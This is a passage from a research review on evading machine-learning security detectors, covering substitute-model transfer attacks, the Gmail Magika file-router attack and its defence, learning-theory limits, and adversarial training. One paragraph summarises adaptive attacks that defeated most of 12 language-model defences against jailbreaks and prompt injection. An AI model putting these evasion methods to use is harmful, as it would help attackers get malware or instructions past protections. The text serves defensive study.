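An attacker who cannot query the target detector freely can develop most of the attack on a substitute model. This works when the two models make similar mistakes, which they often do if they were trained for the same task on similar data.

The substitute does not need to be very accurate. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a malware detector built from 200 decision trees that classified 88.2% of test files correctly. Their substitute, a small neural network trained on the detector's answers, classified only 74.0% correctly. Still, samples made on the substitute with FGSM, the one-step method, fooled the detector up to 52.9% of the time.

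That figure somewhat overstates the danger because it counts every misclassification, and the target detector already misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files. Alevcan and colleagues also altered lists of 30 features, so they did not show that working malware could produce the same values.

PGD, the more thorough search, did worse than FGSM, with a peak of 45.2%. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a long search exploits peculiarities of the substitute model that the target does not share. The PGD alterations were also about 21% smaller on average, which may explain part of the gap. A developer therefore cannot assume that the attack that works best on their own copy of a model will also transfer best.

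### The Gmail case

The most detailed test of substitutes against a real security system involves Gmail. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too long, so Gmail checks attachments in stages. A fast check looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a group of models that includes Magika identifies the file's type and routes it to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner. An attacker who fools Magika may get a malicious PDF sent to a scanner meant for another file type, so the PDF scanner never checks it.

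Google added Magika because it was more accurate than the older rules, and reported that 11% more files reached specialised scanners as a result. Magika's developers had said openly that they did not design it to withstand adversarial samples. Gmail used the same parameters as the version Google had published, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind could calculate their alterations directly on the model they were attacking.

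The first attack on Magika did not require the altered files to still work. On a sample of 1,130 files covering 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. The second attack changed only bytes that can be altered without breaking the file, and was tested on seven common types. Changing thirteen bytes was enough for 90% of these files, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack succeeded every time. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, however large it is, which partly explains why so few changes are enough.

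Those percentages measure how often the attack fooled the router. The paper's abstract mentions sending malware through Gmail right after the 90% figure, so a reader could easily conclude that 90% of altered malware got through. The researchers tested the whole mail system with only one malicious PDF. They chose one that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and removed its file extension because other Gmail rules would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner whatever Magika decided. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled, though some recipients would have had trouble opening a file without an extension. The test shows that malware could get through this way, but not how often it would.

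The researchers then gave the defender a private model and the attacker only substitute models. When the private model had the same design as the substitute but was trained separately, an attacker with one substitute succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes.

The protection weakened as the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them. A change that fools many models probably exploits something they have in common, which the target is likely to share, rather than a quirk of one model. With enough substitutes, the attack succeeded almost as often as a direct attack.

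Other differences between the public and private models also helped for a while. The researchers tried keeping secret which parts of each file the private model reads, but an attacker who trained as many as 4,096 substitutes, each based on a different guess, could still succeed more than 90% of the time. The attacker could use less computation by first sending test files to the private model and using its answers to narrow down the guesses.

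The defence that Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Full encryption would also hide the patterns the model needs, and accuracy dropped as rounds were added. Against this version, an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

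| Target | What the attacker had | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router alone, files need not work | The same model | 5 bytes | 90% misidentified |
| Router alone, seven file types, format preserved | The same model | 13 bytes | 90% misidentified |
| Router alone, retrained privately | One substitute | 10 bytes | 35% misidentified |
| Router alone, with secret scrambling | 512 substitutes | 50 bytes | 20% misidentified |
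| Whole mail system, before the new defence | The same model as the router | One altered PDF without its extension | Delivered |

The drop from 90% to 20% can't be attributed to the scrambling alone, because the attacker in the last router test had also lost access to the model. Some of the remaining 20% may not be successful transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes the router to make errors.

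The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and most common file formats have room for more than a thousand harmless changes, so changing 50 may be hardly more difficult than changing 13. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also say that an attacker who obtained the key, or who could search directly against the deployed model, would do better than one with substitute models. They aimed to stop the router from being the weakest part of the system.

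### Changing what the defence assumed fixed

Adversarial training depends on the limit the developer sets on the size of a change. Against the adversarially trained version of Magika, the attacker's success rate rose to nearly 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, and nothing about malware forced the attacker to stay within that limit. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier also failed when the attacker used a different measure of the size of a change.

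A defence can also depend on the attacker's method staying the same. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Several seemed strong only because they kept standard attacks from getting useful gradients from the model, as one-step training can also do. The researchers developed three techniques to get around this problem and defeated seven of the nine defences.

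The same has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attempts to make a model produce harmful content or follow an outsider's instructions. Some of the defences trained the model on known attacks. In earlier evaluations, which typically used fixed collections of attacks or weak searches, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attackers had generous computing resources, so the results are weak evidence of how much computing a real attacker would need.

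Testing on a fixed attack set can make a defence look much stronger than it is. If old attacks rarely succeed, the defence may have removed a weakness, or it may only have stopped those particular attacks from exploiting it. To find out which, the tester has to let the attacker adapt to the defence.

### Using a different attack

The attackers described so far all kept the same basic attack and altered it until it got past the detector. An attacker could also switch to a different kind of attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that adversarial samples are only one of the methods available.

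In the password-guessing example, the developer might train the detector on guessing traffic with every plausible change in timing and size. The detector may then catch every attempt at guessing, as it was trained to do, but an attacker who finds the password in a leaked database no longer has to guess. That attacker needs only one login, which may look just like the owner's.

Recent incidents involving AI models followed this pattern. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Although the models had considerable technical ability, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they used basic methods, including exposed credentials.

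### Do real attackers go to this much trouble?

The main objection to much of this research is that real attackers seldom use optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial samples or gradient calculations.

They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, it was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that have been known for decades. (This is probably the study that NIST describes, although NIST gives a different total, so the two should not count as separate evidence.)

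Their explanation is that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers rarely measure how much an attack costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time and expertise.

Two other papers apply this argument to network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients or easily query it, and that simple changes made blindly are the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* makes a similar case. Both rely on work led by Apruzzese for the claim that nobody has found a real attacker using gradients, so they add more argument than evidence.

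The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because an incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a successful evasion is one that the detector missed. The phishing data have the same gap. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a slide that asks whether real attackers compute gradients.

The Gmail researchers accept that optimised attacks are rarely the easiest option, but say their own case is an exception. Writing malware that gets past a specialised scanner is hard, while fooling the router required only a few bytes and access to a published model. They add that an attacker could use random trial and error instead of gradients. An organisation that publishes the model it uses, or sells it in a product, should worry more about optimised attacks than one whose detector outsiders cannot examine.

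If most of the difficult phishing pages were unlike the training data, the detector had trouble with new material that attackers had not needed to optimise. In that case, it is unclear whether adversarial training on small, calculated changes would have helped. The phishing data are therefore a reason to doubt the value of that training, but they do not suggest that a fixed detector is safe.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and reducing their costs, partly because cheap, capable open models are widely available. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already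 do.

This is consistent with Apruzzese and colleagues' point that real attacks are simple. But it also makes their economic argument less reassuring, because that argument depends on how much effort each method takes. The contest teams needed hundreds of queries and a lot of human thought. If an AI agent can do the thinking and keep trying overnight, repeatedly testing a fixed detector may become easy enough for attackers who would never have bothered before.

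This is an inference, because the November report covers cyberattacks in general and does not give the number of attackers who tried to evade a machine-learning detector. In a separate, more specific forecast, the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers will use AI-enabled automation to help evade detection, and expects them to experiment with rapid changes to malware.

The November finding that attackers had gained no new capabilities may not hold for long. In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for every organisation.

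## Is there a limit that more training data cannot remove?

More data removes one kind of error. Suppose a detector receives each input as a single number between 0 and 1 and flags everything at or above a threshold. Attacks are exactly the inputs at or above a true threshold that the developer does not know. The developer collects labelled inputs at random and sets the detector's threshold at the lowest attack among them, so the detector misses only attacks that fall in the gap between the true threshold and its own. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 999 training samples leave an average gap of at most 0.001, and the detector misclassifies about one new input in a thousand. With ten times as much data, the gap is about a tenth as wide.

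This assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who finds the gap can choose every attack from inside it, and the detector will miss them all, however narrow the gap is. An attacker using binary search needs at most four more queries to find a gap a tenth as wide. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an attacker can repeat any error they find.

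In the theory of learning from random samples, the VC dimension of a class of detectors is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can label in every possible way. Threshold detectors, which flag every input above a cutoff, have a VC dimension of 1 because none of them can flag the lower of two inputs and accept the higher. A low VC dimension means that a modest number of random samples is enough to train a detector, but it gives no protection against an opponent who chooses the inputs.

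### Counting errors against an adaptive opponent

Online learning theory drops the assumption that samples are random. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) describes a version in which an opponent picks an input, the learner predicts its label, the opponent reveals the correct label, and the learner updates. The learner knows a class of possible rules, and the labels must all agree with one rule in that class. Otherwise, the opponent could call every prediction wrong.

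In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) analysed a simple strategy for this game. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate thresholds and one is correct. The learner predicts whatever the majority of the remaining candidates predict. Each time the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the learner discards them. At most 512 remain after the first error, 256 after the second, and so on. After ten errors only the correct threshold is left, so the learner never makes more than ten, however long the game lasts. The opponent can force all ten by always sending an input that splits the remaining candidates in half.

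The limit does not determine when the errors will occur. As Littlestone notes, the opponent could repeat one input many times before sending anything the learner can't yet handle, so a month without errors is no sign that they have ended.

The number of errors also depends on how the learner updates. Suppose the learner starts with the highest threshold and, after each missed attack, lowers it just enough to catch that one. The opponent can then send an attack one step lower each time. Each error eliminates only one candidate, so the learner can make 1,023 errors. A defender who patches each reported attack and nothing else is in much the same position. Halving avoids this by making larger updates, some of which will cause false alarms. The limit of ten counts both false alarms and missed attacks.

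If a learner stops updating while its threshold is wrong, the opponent can send the same misjudged input every round, so the number of errors has no upper bound.

The true threshold can now be any number between 0 and 1. The opponent starts with 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the learner said "attack", the input was harmless and the threshold must be higher, so the opponent sends 0.75 next. If the learner said "harmless", the opponent sends 0.25. The remaining range always has a midpoint, so the learner is wrong in every round.

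The VC dimension of these thresholds is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension has changed. This is the largest number of errors that an opponent can force on the best possible learner, and it is 10 for the 1,024 thresholds and infinite for the continuum. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the Littlestone dimension is always at least as large as the VC dimension.

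If the learner uses no randomness, an opponent who knows its method can simulate any number of rounds in advance and fix the threshold and the inputs before the game starts, so the opponent does not need to pick each label after hearing the prediction. A real attacker cannot choose which inputs count as attacks, so a learner may make fewer errors in practice. The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible threshold.

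The learner also makes far fewer errors if the opponent must choose and reveal all the inputs in advance. A list of 1,023 inputs can separate at most 1,024 groups of thresholds, so halving makes at most ten errors even on the continuum, whereas an adaptive opponent could force 1,023. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) proves that with a known list of n inputs, the lowest achievable number of errors either grows in proportion to n, grows in proportion to log n, or never exceeds some constant.

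Preparing for the worst opponent can make a learner slightly worse on ordinary data. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) studies learners that must find a range of values, much as a normal-only detector might accept a normal range. The obvious method waits for one value inside the range, then searches for both ends by halving. For 50,847 of the domain sizes below 100,000, an opponent can force this method to make one more mistake than necessary. The paper's optimal method avoids the extra mistake, but it makes more mistakes on average than the obvious method when inputs are random.

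### Learning to resist changes that nobody specified

The min–max objective requires the developer to choose a perturbation set. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) find that when this set is unknown, what a learner can guarantee depends on the kind of attacker it can train against.

The best case is a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that takes any model and labelled input and either returns a change that fools the model or confirms that none exists. The learner queries the oracle on each training input, updates on every attack it receives, and stops after a full pass without one. Each attack counts as an error in Littlestone's game, so with 1,024 thresholds there are at most ten updates. With enough training inputs, the finished model also resists every permitted change to most new inputs, provided the unaltered inputs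 come from the training distribution.

The oracle is hard to build. Someone has to program the perturbation set into it, and even for simple sets a perfect search is generally intractable. PGD's search is also imperfect. If the learner has only an imperfect attacker whose method stays the same, Montasser and colleagues can still guarantee few errors, but only against that attacker. A stronger attacker may cause many more errors.

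The third arrangement most closely resembles a deployed detector. A live attacker knows the current model and attacks a stream of inputs. After each success, the learner receives the altered input with its correct label and updates. Even if the attacker invents new methods, the total number of successful attacks cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension, which is again ten for the 1,024 thresholds.

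Montasser and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of successful attacks. For n thresholds, there is a situation in which some attacker succeeds at least log₂(n − 1)/2 times against any learner, or about five times when n is 1,024. This holds even if the learner knows the distribution of unaltered inputs perfectly, as it would with unlimited clean training data, because clean data don't show which changes this attacker can make. The learner finds that out only by being attacked.

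All of these upper limits assume that some model in the class withstands every attack and that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. Even linear detectors fail the second condition if their weights can take any value, because they then include a continuum of thresholds. Ordinary adversarial training had even less theory behind it. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues wrote that nobody had a formal guarantee that a model trained this way would resist future changes from the same perturbation set, or even those PGD would choose.

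### When resisting one change conflicts with resisting another

Training on several kinds of change at once cannot always cover more attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a case where it fails, using a simple model of the data.

Each input has a label y, which is +1 (attack) or −1 (harmless) with equal probability. One feature, x₀, is a strong clue that equals y with probability p₀. The other d features are weak clues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

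For example, with 100 weak clues and α = 2, η is 0.2. A single weak clue then has the right sign only about 58% of the time, but the sum of all 100 has the right sign 97.7% of the time. If the strong clue is right 95% of the time, a detector could rely on either the strong clue or the sum.

One kind of attack can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.4 here. Another can change the features by a total of 2, either divided among them or applied to just one.

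| Change to an attack | Strong clue, when correct | Average sum of weak clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| Every feature by up to 0.4 | Falls to 0.6 at most | Falls to −20 |
| A total of 2 | Falls to −1 | Falls to 18 at most |

A detector that relies on the strong clue resists only the first kind of change, and one that relies on the sum resists only the second.

Combining the clues does not solve the problem. Suppose someone applies the first change to an attack but leaves its strong clue unchanged. The result has the strong clue of an attack and the weak clues of a harmless input. If someone applies the second change to a harmless input and flips its strong clue, the result has the same distribution. The detector can't tell the two apart, yet they need opposite labels. If it flags 70% of these inputs, it correctly classifies 70% of the altered attacks and 30% of the altered harmless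 inputs.

The same holds for the opposite mixture. A detector's accuracies against the first and second changes therefore add up to at most 100%, so they average at most 50%, which a detector could match by flagging everything. More data would not help, because the argument applies even to a detector built with perfect knowledge of both distributions.

But the proof holds only if someone alters harmless inputs as well as attacks, and an attacker who only wants to evade detection has no reason to do that. In the example, a detector could raise an alert if either the strong clue or the sum were positive. It would still catch about 95% of attacks under either kind of change, but would also flag about 7% of unaltered harmless inputs. Against evasion alone, the conflict therefore leads to more false alarms for the operator. It becomes as severe as the theorem suggests if the attacker also wants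 to overwhelm the analyst with false alerts.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between robustness to small changes in every feature and robustness to small rotations or shifts of an image. With at least 200 weak features and 49 possible positions for the strong feature, separate classifiers can each keep their error below 10% against one kind of change, but a single classifier facing both has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

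The conflict was much milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against small changes to every pixel classified 71.0% of images correctly under those changes, but 16.4% when the attacker could make larger changes to fewer pixels. Training on both kinds raised accuracy to 61.1% when each image faced whichever kind was worse for it. Networks trained and tested on a single kind reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so one network trained on both might have reached 66.2% if there were no conflict.

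On MNIST, training against three kinds of change gave only about 50% accuracy, partly because it hid useful gradients, as one-step training can.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 network trained on small pixel changes and on rotations and shifts classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to pick one kind for each image. When the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their theoretical distribution is much simpler than real data, and that such examples do not necessarily mean the weakness is inevitable in practice.

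### Letting the model decline to answer

Another possible way around the limit is to let a model reject inputs that look tampered with. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this has only a limited advantage over labelling them correctly. Tramèr calls these models "detectors", but they can label inputs as well as reject them, so "rejecting classifier" is a clearer name here.

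Suppose a rejecting classifier labels an original input correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. It can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is always right within ε/2:

1. Give the altered input to the rejecting classifier. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the altered input for something it accepts, and use the label it gives to that.

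The search always succeeds because the original input is within ε/2 of the altered one and the rejecting classifier accepts the original. The label is also correct, because any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, and the rejecting classifier correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance.

The new classifier needs no extra training data, but it is robust within only half the distance, and the search in the second step is intractable for a neural network. The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust within ε/2 into a rejecting one that is robust within ε. It has the same computational problem, and the new model may reject some unaltered inputs.

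Tramèr uses the result mainly to check whether published defences are plausible. One CIFAR-10 defence implied 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 in straight-line distance. By the theorem, a slow classifier built from it would have the same accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Of 14 defences that work by rejecting suspect inputs, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. This doesn't prove the defences wrong, but most of their developers had tested them only on fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several.

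A slow classifier might conceivably outperform the fast ones that researchers compare it with. Tramèr doubts that computing time limits robust classifiers, since adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their own training data. A bigger limitation for security is that the proof requires a true measure of distance, which must be the same in both directions. An attacker can often add padding to a file or pauses to a connection but cannot remove what the attack needs, so the theorem may not apply to malware and network traffic.

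### A guarantee on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues get a stronger result from refusal by giving the model a whole batch of test inputs before it rejects any. The attacker may choose any inputs, with full knowledge of the trained model and the algorithm.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a model h on labelled data. It then looks for a second model of the same class that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such model.

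In the threshold example, the attacker sent every attack from the gap below the detector's threshold. Rejectron would reject all these inputs, because a slightly lower threshold fits the training data equally well but labels them differently.

This works because the true rule also agrees with h on the training data. If h still mislabelled many of the test inputs it accepted, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm rejects few ordinary inputs because models that agree on a large random training sample usually agree on other data from the same source.

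With n training inputs and n test inputs, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are each, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

where d is now the VC dimension. This covers the continuum of thresholds, on which an adaptive opponent could force an error in every round of the online game. The difference is that here the attacker has to submit the whole batch before the model answers.

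The guarantee holds only if the true rule belongs to a class of finite VC dimension and does not change between training and use. Rejectron can also reject any number of the attacker's inputs, so someone has to decide what to do with them. If an analyst has to inspect them, they add to the alerts.

The guarantees are also weak for network security. For a single threshold with n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 1.9%. For a linear detector with 42 features, whose VC dimension is 43, it is about 12%. Even a 1.9% limit would allow 19,000 rejections in a million harmless flows. The error limit applies to the whole batch, so if only 100 of the 100,000 test inputs are attacks, a model could accept all 100 as harmless and still be well within the limit. These are worst-case limits and real performance may be better, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can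 improve on the √(d/n) rate.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

A few of these limits remain however much training data is added. No detector can correctly label two identical inputs that need opposite labels. An attacker can keep exploiting the same error in a detector that is not updated. If the threshold between the two classes can lie anywhere on a continuum, no learner that labels inputs one at a time can guarantee a finite number of errors against every adaptive opponent.

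The last of these is less severe on real computers, because they store numbers with limited precision. A threshold stored in 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so halving makes at most 32 errors. For a linear detector with 42 weights and a threshold, each stored in 32 bits, the limit is 32 × 43 = 1,376 errors. But the learner would have to keep track of up to 2^1,376 candidate detectors, which no computer could do. For a neural network with a million such parameters, the limit is 32 million errors, which is too high to be useful. Likewise, the perfect attack oracle and Tramèr's search are well defined, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently on large networks.

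Much of the rest depends on whether attackers can adapt between answers, whether they gain anything by altering harmless inputs, and whether the defender finds out when they succeed. The limits of ten errors all assume that the learner receives the correct label after each mistake. A successful evasion raises no alert, so in practice that label may arrive weeks later or never.

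## How well does protection carry over to attacks outside the training set?

Until someone finds and labels a successful evasion, a detector has only the protection from its last round of training. The attacker might make a larger change than the developer planned for, a different kind of change, or switch to an attack family the detector has never seen. Each case needs its own test, because a detector can do well in one and fail in another.

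### A larger change of the same kind

Li, Akil and Bertino tested what happens when attackers exceed the planned limit in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*. Their detector converts each Windows program into an image, which a neural network classifies. Each month, the developer retrains the network on a fixed collection of older files plus 500 newly labelled ones, then uses it on the next month's files. The researchers tested it on five months of malware from 2024. Each month, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

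The researchers compared nine versions of the detector. One had no defence. Six were trained with PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 2 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The other two were trained on samples from MalGuise, an attack that alters the program itself. For some of the defended versions, the researchers altered only the newer training files, and for others they altered the older files as well. When they applied PGD to all files, they used two methods, one to find the changes that raised the model's error most and the other to find those that shifted its prediction most.

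The table averages the results over the five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Attack success is the share of altered malware that evades detection, counting only files that all nine versions flagged before alteration. The PGD attacker had full access to the model and made 20 moves, compared with five in training.

| Training | Success of PGD, limit 8 | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
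|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, limit 2, newer files | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD, limit 2, all files (error) | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, limit 2, all files (prediction) | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| PGD, limit 8, newer files | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD, limit 8, all files (error) | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| PGD, limit 8, all files (prediction) | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
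| MalGuise, newer files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, all files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

PGD attacks succeeded every time against the undefended model, even with a limit of 2. Adversarial training with that limit on all files cut their success rate to 3.2% or 3.7%, depending on the method, but altering only the newer files left it at 28.6%. When the attacker's limit rose to 8, the success rate against the best of these trained models rose from 3.2% to 75.9%.

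Training with a limit of 8 reduced the attack's success rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware, down from 70.3%. If these success rates applied to all the malware each version flags, the undefended version would catch none of 100 malware files altered with a limit of 8. The best version trained with a limit of 2 would catch about 16, and the best version trained with a limit of 8 about 50. The real numbers could be lower, because files that all nine versions flagged are probably the easiest to detect.

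The extra training time is small, at under an hour per update for the best PGD versions. The loss in detection matters more, because it affects the operator every day, whether or not anyone attacks with PGD. Attackers may also be unable to use PGD here, because an image with changed pixels may not correspond to a working program.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found a similar pattern with a different measure of size. They represented each Android app as 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, and counted how many the attacker had to flip. Their attack used full access to the detector to search for the fewest flips that would make the detector accept the app.

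| Training | Success with up to 10 flips | Up to 50 flips | No limit | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Repeated gradient steps with random rounding | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| Mixture of attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| Mixture of attacks, plus a second model that looks for altered inputs | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

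The median successful evasion took 4 flips against the undefended detector and between 10 and 30 against the others. Adversarial training made the attacker change more features, but most attacks still succeeded with 50 flips out of 10,000. The results with no limit are weaker evidence about real attacks, because the study altered lists of features rather than apps.

The last column shows that the adversarially trained detectors flagged two to three times as many harmless apps as the undefended one. A developer could also have stopped some attacks by lowering the undefended detector's threshold. Because the study did not compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training. Li and colleagues held the false-positive rate constant, so their figures are a better guide.

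The detector in the bottom row also shows how much a result depends on the attack used. In its developers' own tests, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on flips had succeeded less than 17% of the time.

### A different kind of change

MalGuise takes a function call in a Windows program and redirects it to a new section of the file. The code there runs instructions that do nothing, makes the original call, and returns to where the program left off. MalGuise chooses which calls to redirect by trying different ones and checking the detector's score, so it needs no access to the model itself.

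MalGuise's success rate fell from 12.9% against the undefended detector to 5.1% and 3.2% against the two versions trained on MalGuise samples. Every PGD attack still succeeded against both versions at either limit, as it did against the undefended detector. Training on PGD samples did not clearly help against MalGuise. MalGuise's success rate against those versions ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, and it varied so much from month to month that these figures are hard to distinguish from the undefended 12.9%.

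These results are better evidence about whether MalGuise training protects against PGD than about whether PGD training protects against MalGuise. PGD's success rate was 100% and stayed there after MalGuise training. MalGuise's success rate was only 12.9% before PGD training, which left little room for improvement. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise on MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes instead of an image, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. PGD training might have more effect on a detector that vulnerable.

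Li and colleagues attribute the failure to carry over to differences in how the attacks change the image. PGD alters every pixel a little, while MalGuise makes localised changes that leave most of the image alone. A network can learn to ignore one kind of change without learning to ignore the other, much as a detector in Tramèr and Boneh's example could rely on either the strong clue or the sum of weak ones. Li and colleagues suggest training a separate detector on each attack and raising an alert if either flags a file. They did not test this, and two detectors would usually raise more false alarms than one.

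Earlier malware research found similar limits. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) trained separate models against different attacks. Each resisted the attack it was trained on, but all except one did poorly against at least one other. The exception was trained using repeated gradient steps with random rounding, the same method that let through 51% of Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attacks with ten flips. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), adversarial training was the only defence that helped much, but it worked best against attacks used in training. The paper suggested training on more than one attack.

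Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, did so with eight. The study generated altered flow records on a substitute neural network and tested them on 15 network intrusion detectors. On average, 56% of the altered attacks passed as normal traffic. After adversarial training on samples from all eight methods, 25% did. (The abstract gives 41% as the starting figure, but 56% fits the study's own detection rates.)

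Average attack success more than halved, but success rates varied widely between attacks, even though all of them were in the training set. Success fell to 5% for PGD and 3% for FGSM, which had been among the most effective attacks beforehand. It was still 44% for ZOO, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, and 39% for CW∞, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Ensembles of undefended detectors missed only 9% of the CW∞ samples but 98% of the PGD samples.

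Combining adversarial training with an ensemble reduced the attacks' average success rate to 3%, with ZOO at 27% and every other attack at zero. But the test samples came from the same eight methods and the same substitute model as the training samples, and no attacker adapted to the new detector. Alatawi also trained a classifier that correctly identified the method behind a sample 97% of the time. The methods evidently leave recognisable traces, and a detector that learned those traces could score well on this test but still fail against a new method. Learning the traces would not explain why so many ZOO samples got through, since the classifier recognised them almost perfectly.

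*REPLICANT* tests classifiers against attacks left out of their training. The researchers put seven Android malware classifiers through 15 rounds of attack and retraining, using either a learned attack policy or a method that optimises each app separately. They then ran both attacks, with full access, against every trained classifier. They measured attack success only on malware that all the classifiers had detected in its unaltered form.

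| Attack used in training | Success of the learned policy | Success of separate optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Separate optimisation | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the policy's more varied samples gave better protection against both attacks, including the one the policy had not used. Training on a varied set of samples can therefore protect against an unfamiliar search method.

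However, both attacks added code from the same collection of fragments. The researchers next removed half the available changes from training. When the attacker was also limited to the remaining half, the learned policy succeeded 8.7% of the time against classifiers trained on its samples. When the attacker could use all the changes, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. Against classifiers trained on the full collection, the same attack succeeded only 9.9% of the time. Protection depended far more on whether training had covered the available changes than on whether it had covered the attacker's way of searching through them.

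That is a problem for a developer who has to list the possible changes in advance. The test is extreme, though, because attackers do not usually double their options suddenly. The defense succeeded more often as the researchers restored the missing changes in steps, so smaller omissions did less damage.

### An attack family the detector has never seen

No small change turns a port scan into password guessing, or the reverse. Some researchers still test detectors on altered versions of known attacks to predict how the detectors would handle new ones. Zaro had planned to do the same, and held out whole attack families only to check that the altered attacks were a fair substitute. Zaro found that they were not, and made the mismatch the subject of the study.

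Zaro's study tests whether detectors that withstand altered attacks are also good at detecting new ones. Adversarial training aims to produce such detectors, but none of the detectors in the study had it, so the study does not show whether adversarial training helps or harms the detection of new families.

The traffic came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public benchmark recorded over five days. Other researchers had found errors in how the original release built and labelled its flows. Zaro also removed about 385,000 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates, which left 1.7 million.

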